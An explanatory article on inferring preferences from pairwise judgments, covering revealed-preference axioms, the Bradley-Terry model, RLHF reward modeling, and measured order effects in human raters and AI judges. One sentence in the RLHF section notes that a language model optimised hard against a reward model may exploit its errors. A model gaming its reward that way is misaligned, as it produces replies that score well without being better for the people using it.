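# Inferring preferences from pairwise human judgments that depend on presentation order

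## What does a choice between two options reveal about a preference?

In a pairwise judgment, a person, called the rater, chooses the better of two options. Psychologists were modelling such judgments in the 1920s, and companies that build chatbots now collect them to find out which replies people like better. The rater sees the options either side by side or one after the other, and the display order is which option appears on the left or comes first. Raters often choose differently when the two options swap places. A change in choice caused by display order alone is called an order effect, though many papers call it position bias.

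Order effects matter because people use pairwise choices to rank products, essays and chatbots, and to train AI systems. To see where these effects cause errors, one first needs to know how to infer a preference from choices that display order doesn't affect.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Reply A gives four short steps. Reply B gives the same steps inside a long explanation of how pigment binds to fibre. A rater sees A and B side by side and picks A. The pick is an event that anyone can record, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y".

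### From choices to a ranking

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Older utility theory held that people preferred what gave them more pleasure and chose accordingly. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes revealed-preference theory as taking choice as the basic concept and a preference ordering as only a formal way to represent it. A revealed preference is one inferred from a person's choices rather than from what the person says. Under the simplest rule of inference, X is at least as good as Y for a person who chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. The preference for X is strict if the person also never chooses Y from a set that contains X.

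A set of such preferences amounts to a ranking only if it meets two conditions. The first is completeness: of any two options, the person finds at least one to be at least as good as the other. A rating form can force completeness. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book on training language models, describes an early eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie. A rater with no view on which of two responses is better still had to pick one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gaps in preferences: those that reflection would close in exactly one way, those that could close in several ways, and those that nothing can close. A forced choice looks the same in all three cases, and when the rater has no settled view, even display order could plausibly tip it.

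The second condition is transitivity, which means that a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Three replies make three pairs, so a rater who must pick one reply from each pair can answer in eight ways. Six of these correspond to a ranking. For example, if the rater picks A over B, B over C and A over C, then A wins two comparisons, B wins one and C wins none, which ranks them A, B, C. The other two are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In a cycle, each reply wins once, so the number of wins doesn't give a ranking.

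Counting wins works for any finite number of options, provided that the rater's choices are complete (the rater picks a winner in every pair) and transitive. If the rater prefers A to B, then by transitivity the rater also prefers A to everything that B beats, so A has all of B's wins plus the win over B. The number of wins is therefore a score, because one option has more wins than another exactly when the rater prefers it. The score is only ordinal, so 2, 1 and 0 carry the same information as 100, 7 and −3. No such scores exist without completeness and transitivity.

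People disagree about whether preferences must be transitive. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared preference with length, arguing that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what a number for length measured. But people's preferences can quite naturally form a cycle when different features decide different comparisons. For example, a rater comparing three answers about cleaning a shirt might prefer A to B because A is shorter, B to C because B is more detailed, and C to A because C recommends a professional, who is less likely to ruin the shirt.

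The weak axiom of revealed preference tests whether choices are consistent across different menus of options. If a person chooses X from a menu that contains Y, they must never choose Y and not X from a menu that contains both. Suppose the rater with the cycle now sees all three replies at once. Whichever one the rater picks, another reply beats it in a pair, so the choices violate the axiom. The pairwise choices alone cannot violate it if the rater sees each pair only once, because no two menus then have two replies in common. The strong axiom, which Hendrik Houthakker introduced in 1950, covers that case by ruling out cycles along whole chains of choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the line from these axioms to the tests that Sydney Afriat and Hal Varian later devised for finite sets of observed choices.

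*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) states that if a person picks exactly one option from every possible menu, the choices fit a ranking if and only if they satisfy the weak axiom. The axiom rules out cycles among pairs, as the case of the three replies showed, so the choices from pairs form a ranking. The axiom also implies that an option chosen from a large menu is chosen over each other option on that menu when only those two are offered, so it ranks highest on that menu.

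Amartya Sen objected that people's choices can differ from their preferences. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. A polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket when the alternative is nothing, but takes an apple when the basket also holds an orange. The guest violates the weak axiom despite having liked apples all along. One defence of the axiom is that it applies only when the menu doesn't change what the chooser knows about the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* doubts that anyone can identify those cases without relying on a criterion much like the axiom itself. Economists such as Faruk Gul, Wolfgang Pesendorfer and Ken Binmore give a more thorough reply, which is that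 preference isn't separate from choice. They hold that a preference ordering captures a pattern of choices, not a state of mind that causes them, and should be judged by how well it describes behaviour. This view is workable for predicting what raters will click, but much less suitable for giving people the replies they think better, because it would also count a habit of clicking on the left as a preference.

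### Why real choices need probabilities

The theory so far allows one answer per pair, but real raters give more than one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the chatbot's greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The rater was scoring single replies, not comparing pairs, and the researchers take such a wide spread as a sign that the rater had no preference to report. By contrast, they consider a rater who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts to have a weak preference that one can measure and use. They treat variation that depends on the wording of a question or the order of presentation as a separate case, and think a model should not learn it.

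Small differences are another reason to describe preferences with probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so a drinker is indifferent between any two adjacent cups but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. If preference is all-or-nothing, indifference can't be transitive here. In a probabilistic theory, the drinker can choose the less sweet of two neighbours 50.1% of the time, and these small advantages can add up to a clear preference between the first cup and the last.

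The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, does exactly this adding up. Each option has a score r, and the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

A's score minus B's is the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses A over B. If reply A has a score of 2, B a score of 1 and C a score of 0, then P(A over B) is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The probabilities for all three pairs are as follows.

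| Choice | Score difference | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.73 |
| B over C | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.73 |
| A over C | 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 0.88 |

Adding 10 to every score would change nothing in the table, so judgments can determine only the differences between scores. Under the model, the first two probabilities also determine the third, which must be 0.88 as in the last row, because odds multiply along the chain. If raters chose A over C only 75% of the time, their majority choices would still give a consistent ranking, but no set of scores would reproduce all three probabilities. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models, Lambert calls the model "not a law of nature" but a useful approximation that worked in early systems and remained in use.

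### How RLHF fits the model

Chatbot developers use these scores mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the usual procedure in three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good replies that people have written. They then collect pairwise judgments on the model's own replies and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any reply a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that its replies earn high scores. Developers use pairwise judgments because people often find it much easier to say which of two replies is better than to write an ideal one, and because such judgments suit questions without a correct answer, such as which of two poems is better.

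A reward model is usually itself a language model, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a number. For a prompt x and a reply y it computes a score r(x, y). Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means that they look for the scores under which the raters' actual choices are most probable. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of one recorded choice is σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). Taking the logarithm turns the product over many judgments into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The loss for a single judgment is therefore

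loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

With the scores above, each choice of A over B adds 0.31 to the loss, and each choice of B over A adds 1.31. A more surprising choice adds more loss and changes the scores more. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the total loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(73/27), or 0.99, which is almost exactly the difference of 1 in the table.

In the last stage, developers train the language model to maximise the average score of its replies minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. They include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and optimising strongly for its scores may exploit its errors instead of improving the replies.

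Information is lost when judgments are reduced to a single score. In the early work with the eight-point scale, developers reduced the graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Some judgments come from AI judges, language models that stand in for human raters, and Lambert notes that the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists, among the assumptions RLHF has inherited from older fields, that human preferences exist and that all of them can be quantified and measured. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert goes further and says that RLHF data meet essentially none of the conditions of classical utility theory, including completeness and transitivity.

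### The missing display order

Another assumption is order invariance, which means that the probability of a rater preferring one reply to another doesn't depend on which reply the rater saw first. The loss takes a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected reply, but not the order in which the replies were shown. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) makes this assumption explicit by defining the target of reward learning as the probability of preferring one reply to another, given the prompt and the *unordered* pair. Under this definition, the probability of choosing A must be the same whether A is on the left or the right.

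Suppose raters choose A over B 80% of the time when A comes first but 60% when A comes second. The log-odds of choosing A are 1.39 in the first order and 0.41 in the second, but the standard model fits only one score difference for the pair. If the developer always puts A first, the fitted difference is 1.39. If each order occurs half the time, raters choose A in 70% of cases and the fitted difference is 0.85. The two estimates differ only because of the order in which the replies were shown, since the replies and raters are the same.

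The usual form of revealed-preference theory has the same gap because it describes a menu as a set, which has no order. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of someone who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order, ignores their contents and takes the top one. An observer who knows only the names will conclude that the chooser thinks candidate A is better. They also describe someone who goes through a list and takes the first satisfactory option, or the last option if none is satisfactory. A rater who follows this rule picks whichever of A and B comes first if both are satisfactory, and whichever comes second if neither is. An observer who doesn't record the order would see A chosen on some days and B on others, and would have to call the rater inconsistent or indifferent, even though the rule is systematic. Rubinstein and Salant see no reason to discard the order when an observer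 can record it.

Statisticians have long had versions of the Bradley-Terry model with a term for presentation order, but even recent work on order effects may omit that term for human judgments. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave each of 21 AI judges its own order term, but they modeled the human comparisons used to calibrate those judges with score differences alone. This omission is harmless if display order hardly affects human raters, or if the order was well balanced when the judgments were collected.

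## How much does presentation order change pairwise judgments?

Researchers can detect an order effect by showing a rater the same pair twice and swapping the two replies the second time. The rater may choose A both times, B both times, whichever reply comes first both times, or whichever comes second both times. Take again the raters who choose A 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. If their two answers are independent, the four outcomes have these probabilities:

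| Outcome | Choice when A is first | Choice when B is first | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A twice | A | A | 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 |
| B twice | B | B | 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 |
| First twice | A | B | 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32 |
| Second twice | B | A | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 |

These raters pick the same position twice in 44% of cases, but nearly the same figure can arise without any order effect. Raters who choose A 70% of the time in either order have a 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 probability of "first twice" and a 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 probability of "second twice", for a total of 42%. Random noise adds equally to the last two rows, because each requires one choice of A and one of B, so subtracting one row from the other cancels it. The difference is 20 points for the first group of raters and zero for the second.

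This difference is exactly the change in probability that comes from display order. If p is the probability of choosing A when A comes first, and q is the probability of choosing A when A comes second, then

P(first twice) − P(second twice) = p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

The difference equals p − q even if the two answers aren't independent. But a rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will show a smaller order effect than one who judges the pair afresh.

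The difference can be zero even when order affects the judgments. If a rater favours the first reply on half the pairs and the second reply on the other half, the two tendencies cancel. One way to detect this is to repeat some pairs without swapping them and check whether swapping changes more answers than repeating does. The other is to check whether the total of the last two rows is above 50%. Noise alone can't push it that high, because 2p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 50% when p is one half.

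Many datasets contain only one judgment per pair. If the display order was random, the share of choices that went to the first position still measures the effect of order. In the example, raters choose the first reply 80% of the time when it is A and 40% of the time when it is B, for an average of 60%. That is 10 points above 50%, or half of the 20-point difference in how often they choose A between the two orders. If the order wasn't random, a high share for one position may only mean that better replies appeared there more often.

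### Order effects in everyday choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and they instead cited differences that didn't exist. The result shows how strong an order effect can be when quality gives no guidance, but not how often position would overturn a real preference.

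Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, cites an internal American Airlines study from 1981, which found that travel agents booked the first flight displayed 53% of the time and a flight from the first screen almost 92% of the time. Smaller airlines alleged that American and United were manipulating the order on their reservation systems, and the US government later regulated the displays. The 53% figure doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the flights differed, nobody swapped their positions, and the first one listed may often have been a good one.

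Candidates whose names come first on a ballot are more likely to win, mainly at the expense of those in the middle. Salant lists studies that found first-position advantages in US federal and primary elections, in Australian federal elections and in local elections in California. Contests with live performances tend to favour later contestants, who received higher scores from judges in world figure skating, synchronised swimming, the Eurovision Song Contest and the Queen Elisabeth Contest for violin and piano. But hearing the options one after another doesn't always favour the last. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that human judges of debates more often picked the correct side when it spoke first.

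### Why order might matter

Researchers have proposed several causes, and they don't all push in the same direction. Someone reading down a list may pay more attention to the first few options, which favours the top. Someone judging a series of performances may remember the latest one most vividly, which favours the end. A third possibility is that the first option becomes a reference point that later options have to beat. Salant describes a chooser who goes through a list with a current favourite in mind and gives that favourite a bonus. The chooser replaces favourite y with a new option x only if

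u(x) > u(y) + b(y),

where u is the value of an option and b is the bonus. With two replies and a constant bonus, the first one wins whenever the gap in value is smaller than the bonus. If the gap is larger than the bonus, the better reply wins in either order.

Order effects can also come from saving effort. In Salant's model, a person reads options one at a time and keeps only a limited record of what has appeared. To be sure of choosing the best option, the person must remember the best one so far, which takes nearly as many mental states as there are possible options. A person who stops at the first satisfactory option only needs to know whether one has appeared. Salant proves that every rule that needs fewer mental states than choosing the best makes some choices depend on order. A paid rater with two long replies to read has a similar reason to save effort, and could read the first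 reply closely and only check the second for obvious improvements.

### Measurements on raters of AI outputs

Few studies have directly measured order effects in people who rate AI outputs, and the better-controlled ones are consistent with at most a modest effect. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a swap test in which 75 crowd workers each compared 15 pairs of AI answers in both orders. On average, workers chose the same position both times in 20% of pairs, counting only the position they favoured more. The rate for the other position is between zero and 20%, so the two rates could differ by up to 20 points.

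The researchers compared the workers' 20% with 32% for Vicuna, one of the AI judges in the same study. To decide whether an AI judge was biased, they used a baseline of about 25%, which is how often a judge flipping a coin would choose the first-shown reply both times. This is a poor test for an order effect, because a judge with clear preferences can fall below 25% even if it favors one position. GPT-4 chose the first-shown reply both times in 17% of cases and the second both times in 6%, an 11-point gap even though both rates are below the baseline.

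*PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of chatbots in ten Indian languages, found that order changed judgments less. The researchers put each model on each side equally often and repeated 10% of the comparisons with the sides flipped. The human verdict stayed the same in over 90% of these repeats, and raters did not particularly favour either side. This is good evidence against a large order effect in that setting. However, each verdict was a majority vote of three raters, which removes some individual noise. The study also paired weak models with strong ones, so many comparisons were probably easy.

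Two other sets of human judgments do favour one position, but not the same one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that raters may favour what they read last, but also that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected human judgments on 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages. When annotators didn't declare a tie, they chose response A in 58% to 64% of cases on four of the five criteria. Both sets of figures would measure an order effect only if the replies in the two positions were equally good on average.

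Data from Chatbot Arena could provide a more precise answer. On this public website, visitors see answers from two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better one. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanied the release of 140,000 conversations from the site. The data record whether the winner was "model_a" or "model_b", so counting the votes by side would be easy, but the post doesn't report that count. If the site assigned sides at random, even a one-percentage-point preference for one side would be detectable in a sample of that size.

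### Judgments that change without a swap

Raters also change their minds when the order stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

A rater who picks the favoured reply 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would also agree with their earlier choice 68% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In a swap test with no order effect, this rater would choose whichever reply was shown first both times in 16% of pairs, and whichever was shown second both times in another 16%. Swapping would seem to change almost a third of the judgments, but all of that change would be noise. The 68% measured from 75 comparisons is also uncertain. The true rate could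 plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the range is probably wider because only ten people took part.

Aggregate judgments can be stable even when individual raters are not. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that didn't change over time. Voters became harder to satisfy between January and August 2024, as the share who said both answers were bad rose by 1.91 percentage points a month. But among voters who picked a winner, the stronger model won 66.5% of the time, with no trend over the period.

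Wu instead tested whether raters notice when someone changes their recorded choice. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI replies and then explained their choices. Four times per participant, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to detect 91% of these 200 substitutions, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen a reply that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

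The experiment suggests that a rater's explanation is weak evidence about what caused the choice. The people who chose stockings also gave reasons, and none of them mentioned position. Asking raters whether display order influenced them is therefore a poor substitute for swapping the replies. The experiment isn't evidence of an order effect, because participants had already chosen before the substitution, and it doesn't show that they would choose differently if asked again. It may also overstate how little they noticed, since 40% showed some sign of awareness and some of their explanations fitted the reply they had originally picked.

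### AI judges

It's much easier to run these tests on AI judges, because a researcher can present the same pair to a model as many times as necessary. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported strong order effects in every judge it covered, most of which favoured the first position. More recent judges vary widely. Mikhailov and colleagues ran twelve AI judges on their pairs in both orders. On average, the first reply won twice in 15.0% of comparisons and the second won twice in 4.2%, a difference of 10.8 points. Six of the twelve show how little that average says about any one judge:

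| AI judge | First twice | Second twice | Difference (points) | Verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | +42.2 | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | +15.4 | 67.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | +1.1 | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 4.0% | −0.1 | 78.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | −1.1 | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | −5.1 | 83.2% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because the judges could declare a tie, and some did so in only one of the two orders. Much of the average lean towards the first reply comes from small models, while GPT-5 leans slightly towards the second. Averaged over the judges, the effect of order was strongest when they assessed relevance and weakest when they assessed how natural the replies sounded.

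DeepSeek-V3 has almost no overall lean, but its verdict changed in 22% of comparisons. These changes could be noise or order effects that cancel across pairs. Repeating the same question without a swap can tell the two apart. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this with 15 AI judges in *Judging the Judges*. They asked each judge some questions three times and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. GPT-4 scored 0.97 on MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. With two possible answers and three attempts, this means any two attempts agreed about 94% of the time. When the researchers swapped the replies, GPT-4 chose the same winner only 82% of the time.

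Repeating a question changed about 6% of GPT-4's answers, while swapping the replies changed 18%. Most of the extra changes must come from display order. But GPT-4's overall lean was only 0.02 on a scale from −1 (always the first reply) to 1 (always the second), because it favoured the first reply on some pairs and the second on others, and these effects nearly cancelled out. A researcher who looked only at the overall lean would wrongly conclude that order didn't matter.

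In some cases order decides most of the outcomes. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports on 27 runs in which language models chose between texts in both orders. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. Noise could in principle account for 40%, but not for 84%, since independent coin flips would produce about 50%.

A judge's lean can also vary by task. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench but favoured the second reply on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. In *PerSo* (2026), a persuasion study that randomised the order of two persuaders, 12 of 15 models chose the first persuader between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. Small samples make such leans hard to establish. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won a majority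 on 17 of 29 questions with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, which could easily be chance. With GPT-4o-mini it won a majority on 21 of 29, which is probably not chance.

One reason for these reversals may be the quality of the options. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between résumés and between paint colours for a child's room. They grouped the options into four levels of quality so that each model compared options of similar quality. All three models tended to choose the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, although the quality level at which this preference reversed differed between models. Rubinstein and Salant's chooser, who takes the first satisfactory option, or the last one if none is satisfactory, would behave the same way. This doesn't prove that the models follow such a rule,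 and Yin and colleagues know of no study that has found the same reversal in people.

### Why close pairs show the largest effects

When two options are equally good, an order effect may simply break the tie, which does little harm. It is more serious if the judge prefers one option and order overrides that preference. To separate the two cases, Yin and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature zero, where answers are almost fully predictable, each model chose the same position at least 98% of the time at every level of colour quality, so the models seemed to have no preference between the colours. At temperature 1, however, eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality level showed a significant preference for one colour when the researchers gave both orders equal weight.

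Random noise in judgments can reveal a preference that an order effect hides. Suppose that option A is worth 5 to a judge, option B is worth 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. Without noise, the first option always wins, by 5.2 to 5.1 if it is A and by 5.3 to 5 if it is B, so the judge looks indifferent despite slightly preferring B. If a random number drawn uniformly between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first option's value, A wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, while B wins 87.5% of the time when it does. Averaged over both orders, B wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference. If B were worth 6 instead, the bonus of 0.2 would be too small to change the result, and B would win in both orders with or without the noise.

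The Bradley-Terry formula gives a similar result when judgments are probabilistic. Suppose that coming first adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing a reply and coming second subtracts 0.5. If replies A and B have equal scores, raters choose A 62% of the time when it comes first and 38% of the time when it comes second, a difference of 24 points. If A's score is 3 higher than B's, the probabilities are 97% and 92%, a difference of 5 points. Order shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both cases, but that shift changes the probability less when the choice is already nearly certain.

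The measurements fit this explanation. Shi and colleagues found that AI judges became more consistent under swapping as the gap in quality between the answers grew, although there were many exceptions. In the human data from Wang and colleagues, raters called the second response "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and the first "slightly better" in 14.8%. This difference accounts for 3.7 of the 5.1 percentage points by which the second response led overall. Unequal quality on the two sides could produce the same pattern, so this is weaker evidence than a swap test. Judgments also tend to be noisier for close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones, though the sample is too small to be sure of the gap.

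Any measured order effect therefore depends on which pairs the researchers chose. Yin and colleagues matched their options for quality, which makes order effects easy to find. *PARIKSHA* compared every model with every other, including some much better than others, and found that judgments were over 90% consistent. Typical RLHF data are probably closer to Yin and colleagues' pairs, because raters compare replies from the same language model. If so, display order will affect those judgments more than the consistency in *PARIKSHA* suggests.

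## How can a ranking be recovered by showing every pair in both orders?

Showing a rater each pair in both orders lets researchers measure the order effect and build a ranking. A reply that wins in both orders ranks above the other, and two replies that win once each are tied. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, proved when this rule gives a consistent ranking. Their theory assumes that a rater always makes the same choice from the same list, so noisy judgments need a statistical model.

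### Choosing from a list

A list is a sequence of different options, so (A, B) and (B, A) are separate lists, and a rater may choose differently from each. A choice function from lists, c, gives the one option the rater picks from each list. For example, c(A, B) = A means the rater picks A when A comes before B.

This definition allows some odd ways of choosing. A person might read down a list, stop at the first option worse than the one before it, and take the better of the two. If the options are worth 5, 3 and 9, in that order, this person takes the 5 and never reaches the 9.

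Rubinstein and Salant consider two axioms that rule out such behaviour. Partition independence concerns choosing in stages. Suppose the rater cuts a list into two parts, picks a winner from each, and then chooses between the two winners in their original order. The result must be the same as choosing from the whole list at once, wherever the cut falls:

c(L₁ followed by L₂) = c(c(L₁), c(L₂)).

The other axiom, list independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the rater's choice stay the same when an option they didn't choose is deleted. The person who stopped at the 5 violates it, because they would have chosen the 9 if the 3 hadn't been there.

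The two axioms are equivalent. Suppose a rater's choice never changes when unchosen options are removed, and this rater picks X from a long list. The list is then split into two parts, with X in, say, the second. The rater still picks X after the first part is removed, so X wins the second part. The rater also picks X when only X and the winner of the first part remain, so X wins the final pair. Choosing in stages therefore leads to X too.

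For the converse, suppose a rater makes the same choice wherever the list is cut, and picks X from the whole list. Let Y be any option after X. If we cut just before Y, X must win the first part, because the overall winner has to win its own part. If we cut just after Y, X must beat the winner of everything after Y. Removing Y leaves only the options before it and the options after it, so X still wins. The same argument works if Y comes before X.

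### From two orders to one ranking

The construction compares c(A, B) with c(B, A) for every pair. If both are A, the rater strictly prefers A. If c(A, B) = A and c(B, A) = B, the options are tied and the rater chooses the one shown first. If c(A, B) = B and c(B, A) = A, they are tied and the rater chooses the one shown last.

Rubinstein and Salant prove that a choice function satisfies the axioms exactly when these comparisons form a ranking, possibly with ties, in which each group of tied options is labeled "first" or "last". From any list, the rater takes the highest-ranked option. If several options tie for highest, the rater takes the first or last of them, according to their label. An employer who grades all applicants and hires the one with the best grade chooses this way if, for example, ties always go to the applicant interviewed first.

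The axioms make strict preference transitive. If the rater picks A over B and B over C in both orders, then the rater also picks A over C in both orders. The choice from the list (A, B, C) can be made in stages, starting with B and C. B beats C, and A then beats B, so the rater picks A from the whole list. Deleting B can't change that choice, so c(A, C) = A. In the list (C, B, A), B beats C and A beats B, so the rater again picks A, and deleting B gives c(C, A) = A.

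A similar argument applies to ties. If whichever option is shown first wins between A and B, and likewise between B and C, then A wins from (A, B, C) and C wins from (C, B, A). Deleting B from both lists shows that whichever option is shown first also wins between A and C.

Under these axioms, display order can determine which of two tied options the rater chooses, but it can never make the rater choose a worse option over a better one. If the rater also satisfies order invariance, the ranking is strict, with no ties.

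Different groups can have different labels. For example, a chooser who takes the first satisfactory option, or the last option if none is satisfactory, satisfies both axioms. All satisfactory options form one group labeled "first", and all unsatisfactory options form a lower group labeled "last".

### A worked example with four options

Suppose a rater judges replies A, B, C and D, and sees each of the six pairs in both orders. The table shows the twelve choices.

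| Pair | Choice in this order | Choice after the swap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A | A preferred |
| A, C | A | A | A preferred |
| A, D | A | A | A preferred |
| B, C | B | C | Tied, first wins |
| B, D | B | B | B preferred |
| C, D | C | C | C preferred |

The ranking is A, then B and C together, then D. Counting wins gives the same answer, with 6 for A, 3 each for B and C, and 0 for D. If the axioms hold, these twelve judgments also determine what the rater would pick from each of the 48 longer lists. For example, the rater would pick C from (D, C, B), because B and C tie for best and C comes before B.

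Now change one row, so that the second option always wins between C and D. The rater picks D from (C, D) and C from (D, C). Consider the list (C, B, D). When two of these options appear in this order, C beats B, B beats D and D beats C. No choice from the full list can satisfy the deletion axiom:

- If the rater picks C, deleting B should leave C as the choice, but D beats C.
- If the rater picks B, deleting D should leave B as the choice, but C beats B.
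- If the rater picks D, deleting C should leave D as the choice, but B beats D.

Partition independence also fails, because the final choice depends on how the options are divided. If the rater first chooses between B and D, B wins and then loses to C. If the rater first chooses between C and B, C wins and then loses to D.

Changing the result between B and D wouldn't help. C is in one tie that goes to the option shown first and another that goes to the option shown last, and the axioms never allow this combination. For instance, if B and D were tied with the option shown first winning, then the option shown first would also have to win between C and D.

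The win totals would not reveal the problem. With the changed row, A has 6 wins, B has 3, C has 2 and D has 1, which looks like a good ranking. A researcher has to check the pattern of choices as well as the totals.

Real judgments may well contain such combinations. Rubinstein and Salant cite experiments by David Houston and colleagues in which people chose between two options shown one after the other. People preferred the second option when the two shared their bad features and differed in their good ones, and the first when the two shared their good features and differed in their bad ones. A reply could easily share its strengths with one competitor and its weaknesses with another.

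The axioms also exclude order effects that outweigh small differences in quality. Suppose that being shown first makes up for any quality gap below 1.5, and that three replies have qualities of 0, 1 and 2. When two replies differ by 1, whichever is shown first wins, so they look tied, but the best reply beats the worst in both orders. No ranking can treat both of these close pairs as tied and still put the best reply above the worst. Since order effects tend to be largest for close pairs, the ranking with ties will often be only an approximation.

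### Why pairs alone don't guarantee a ranking

The proof of transitivity uses choices from lists of three. If the data contain only pairs, both axioms hold automatically. A pair can be cut in only one place, which leaves the same two options to choose between, and deleting the unchosen option leaves only the chosen one. A rater could therefore pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each in both orders, and satisfy both axioms on every pair. These choices show no order effect, but they don't form a ranking.

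When raters judge only pairs, their judgments may not be transitive, so transitivity has to be tested. With three options, a rater who sees every pair in both orders makes six judgments, which have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. Only 20 of these fit a ranking of the kind Rubinstein and Salant describe: 6 have no ties, 12 have one tied pair, and 2 have all three options tied. A rater who flipped a coin for every judgment would therefore pass the test 31% of the time. If each pair appeared in only one order, the same rater would pass 75% of the time, because six of the eight possible patterns fit a ranking. With four options, the coin-flipper would pass about 3% of the time with both orders and 38% with one. Showing both orders therefore makes inconsistent judgments much easier to detect.

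A researcher could instead test the axioms directly by collecting some choices from lists of three. But *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (2026) proposes that people come closer to maximising utility when they see options in successive pairs, because their attention is limited. If so, a rater with transitive preferences could still make a choice from a list of three that disagrees with their pairwise choices, because the longer list overloaded them.

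A rule from welfare economics has the same limitation. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) asked how to judge which options are better for a person whose choices conflict. They use "ancillary condition" to mean a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but has no bearing on which option is better. Display order is a natural example. Under their rule, X ranks above Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available, regardless of the other options and the ancillary condition.

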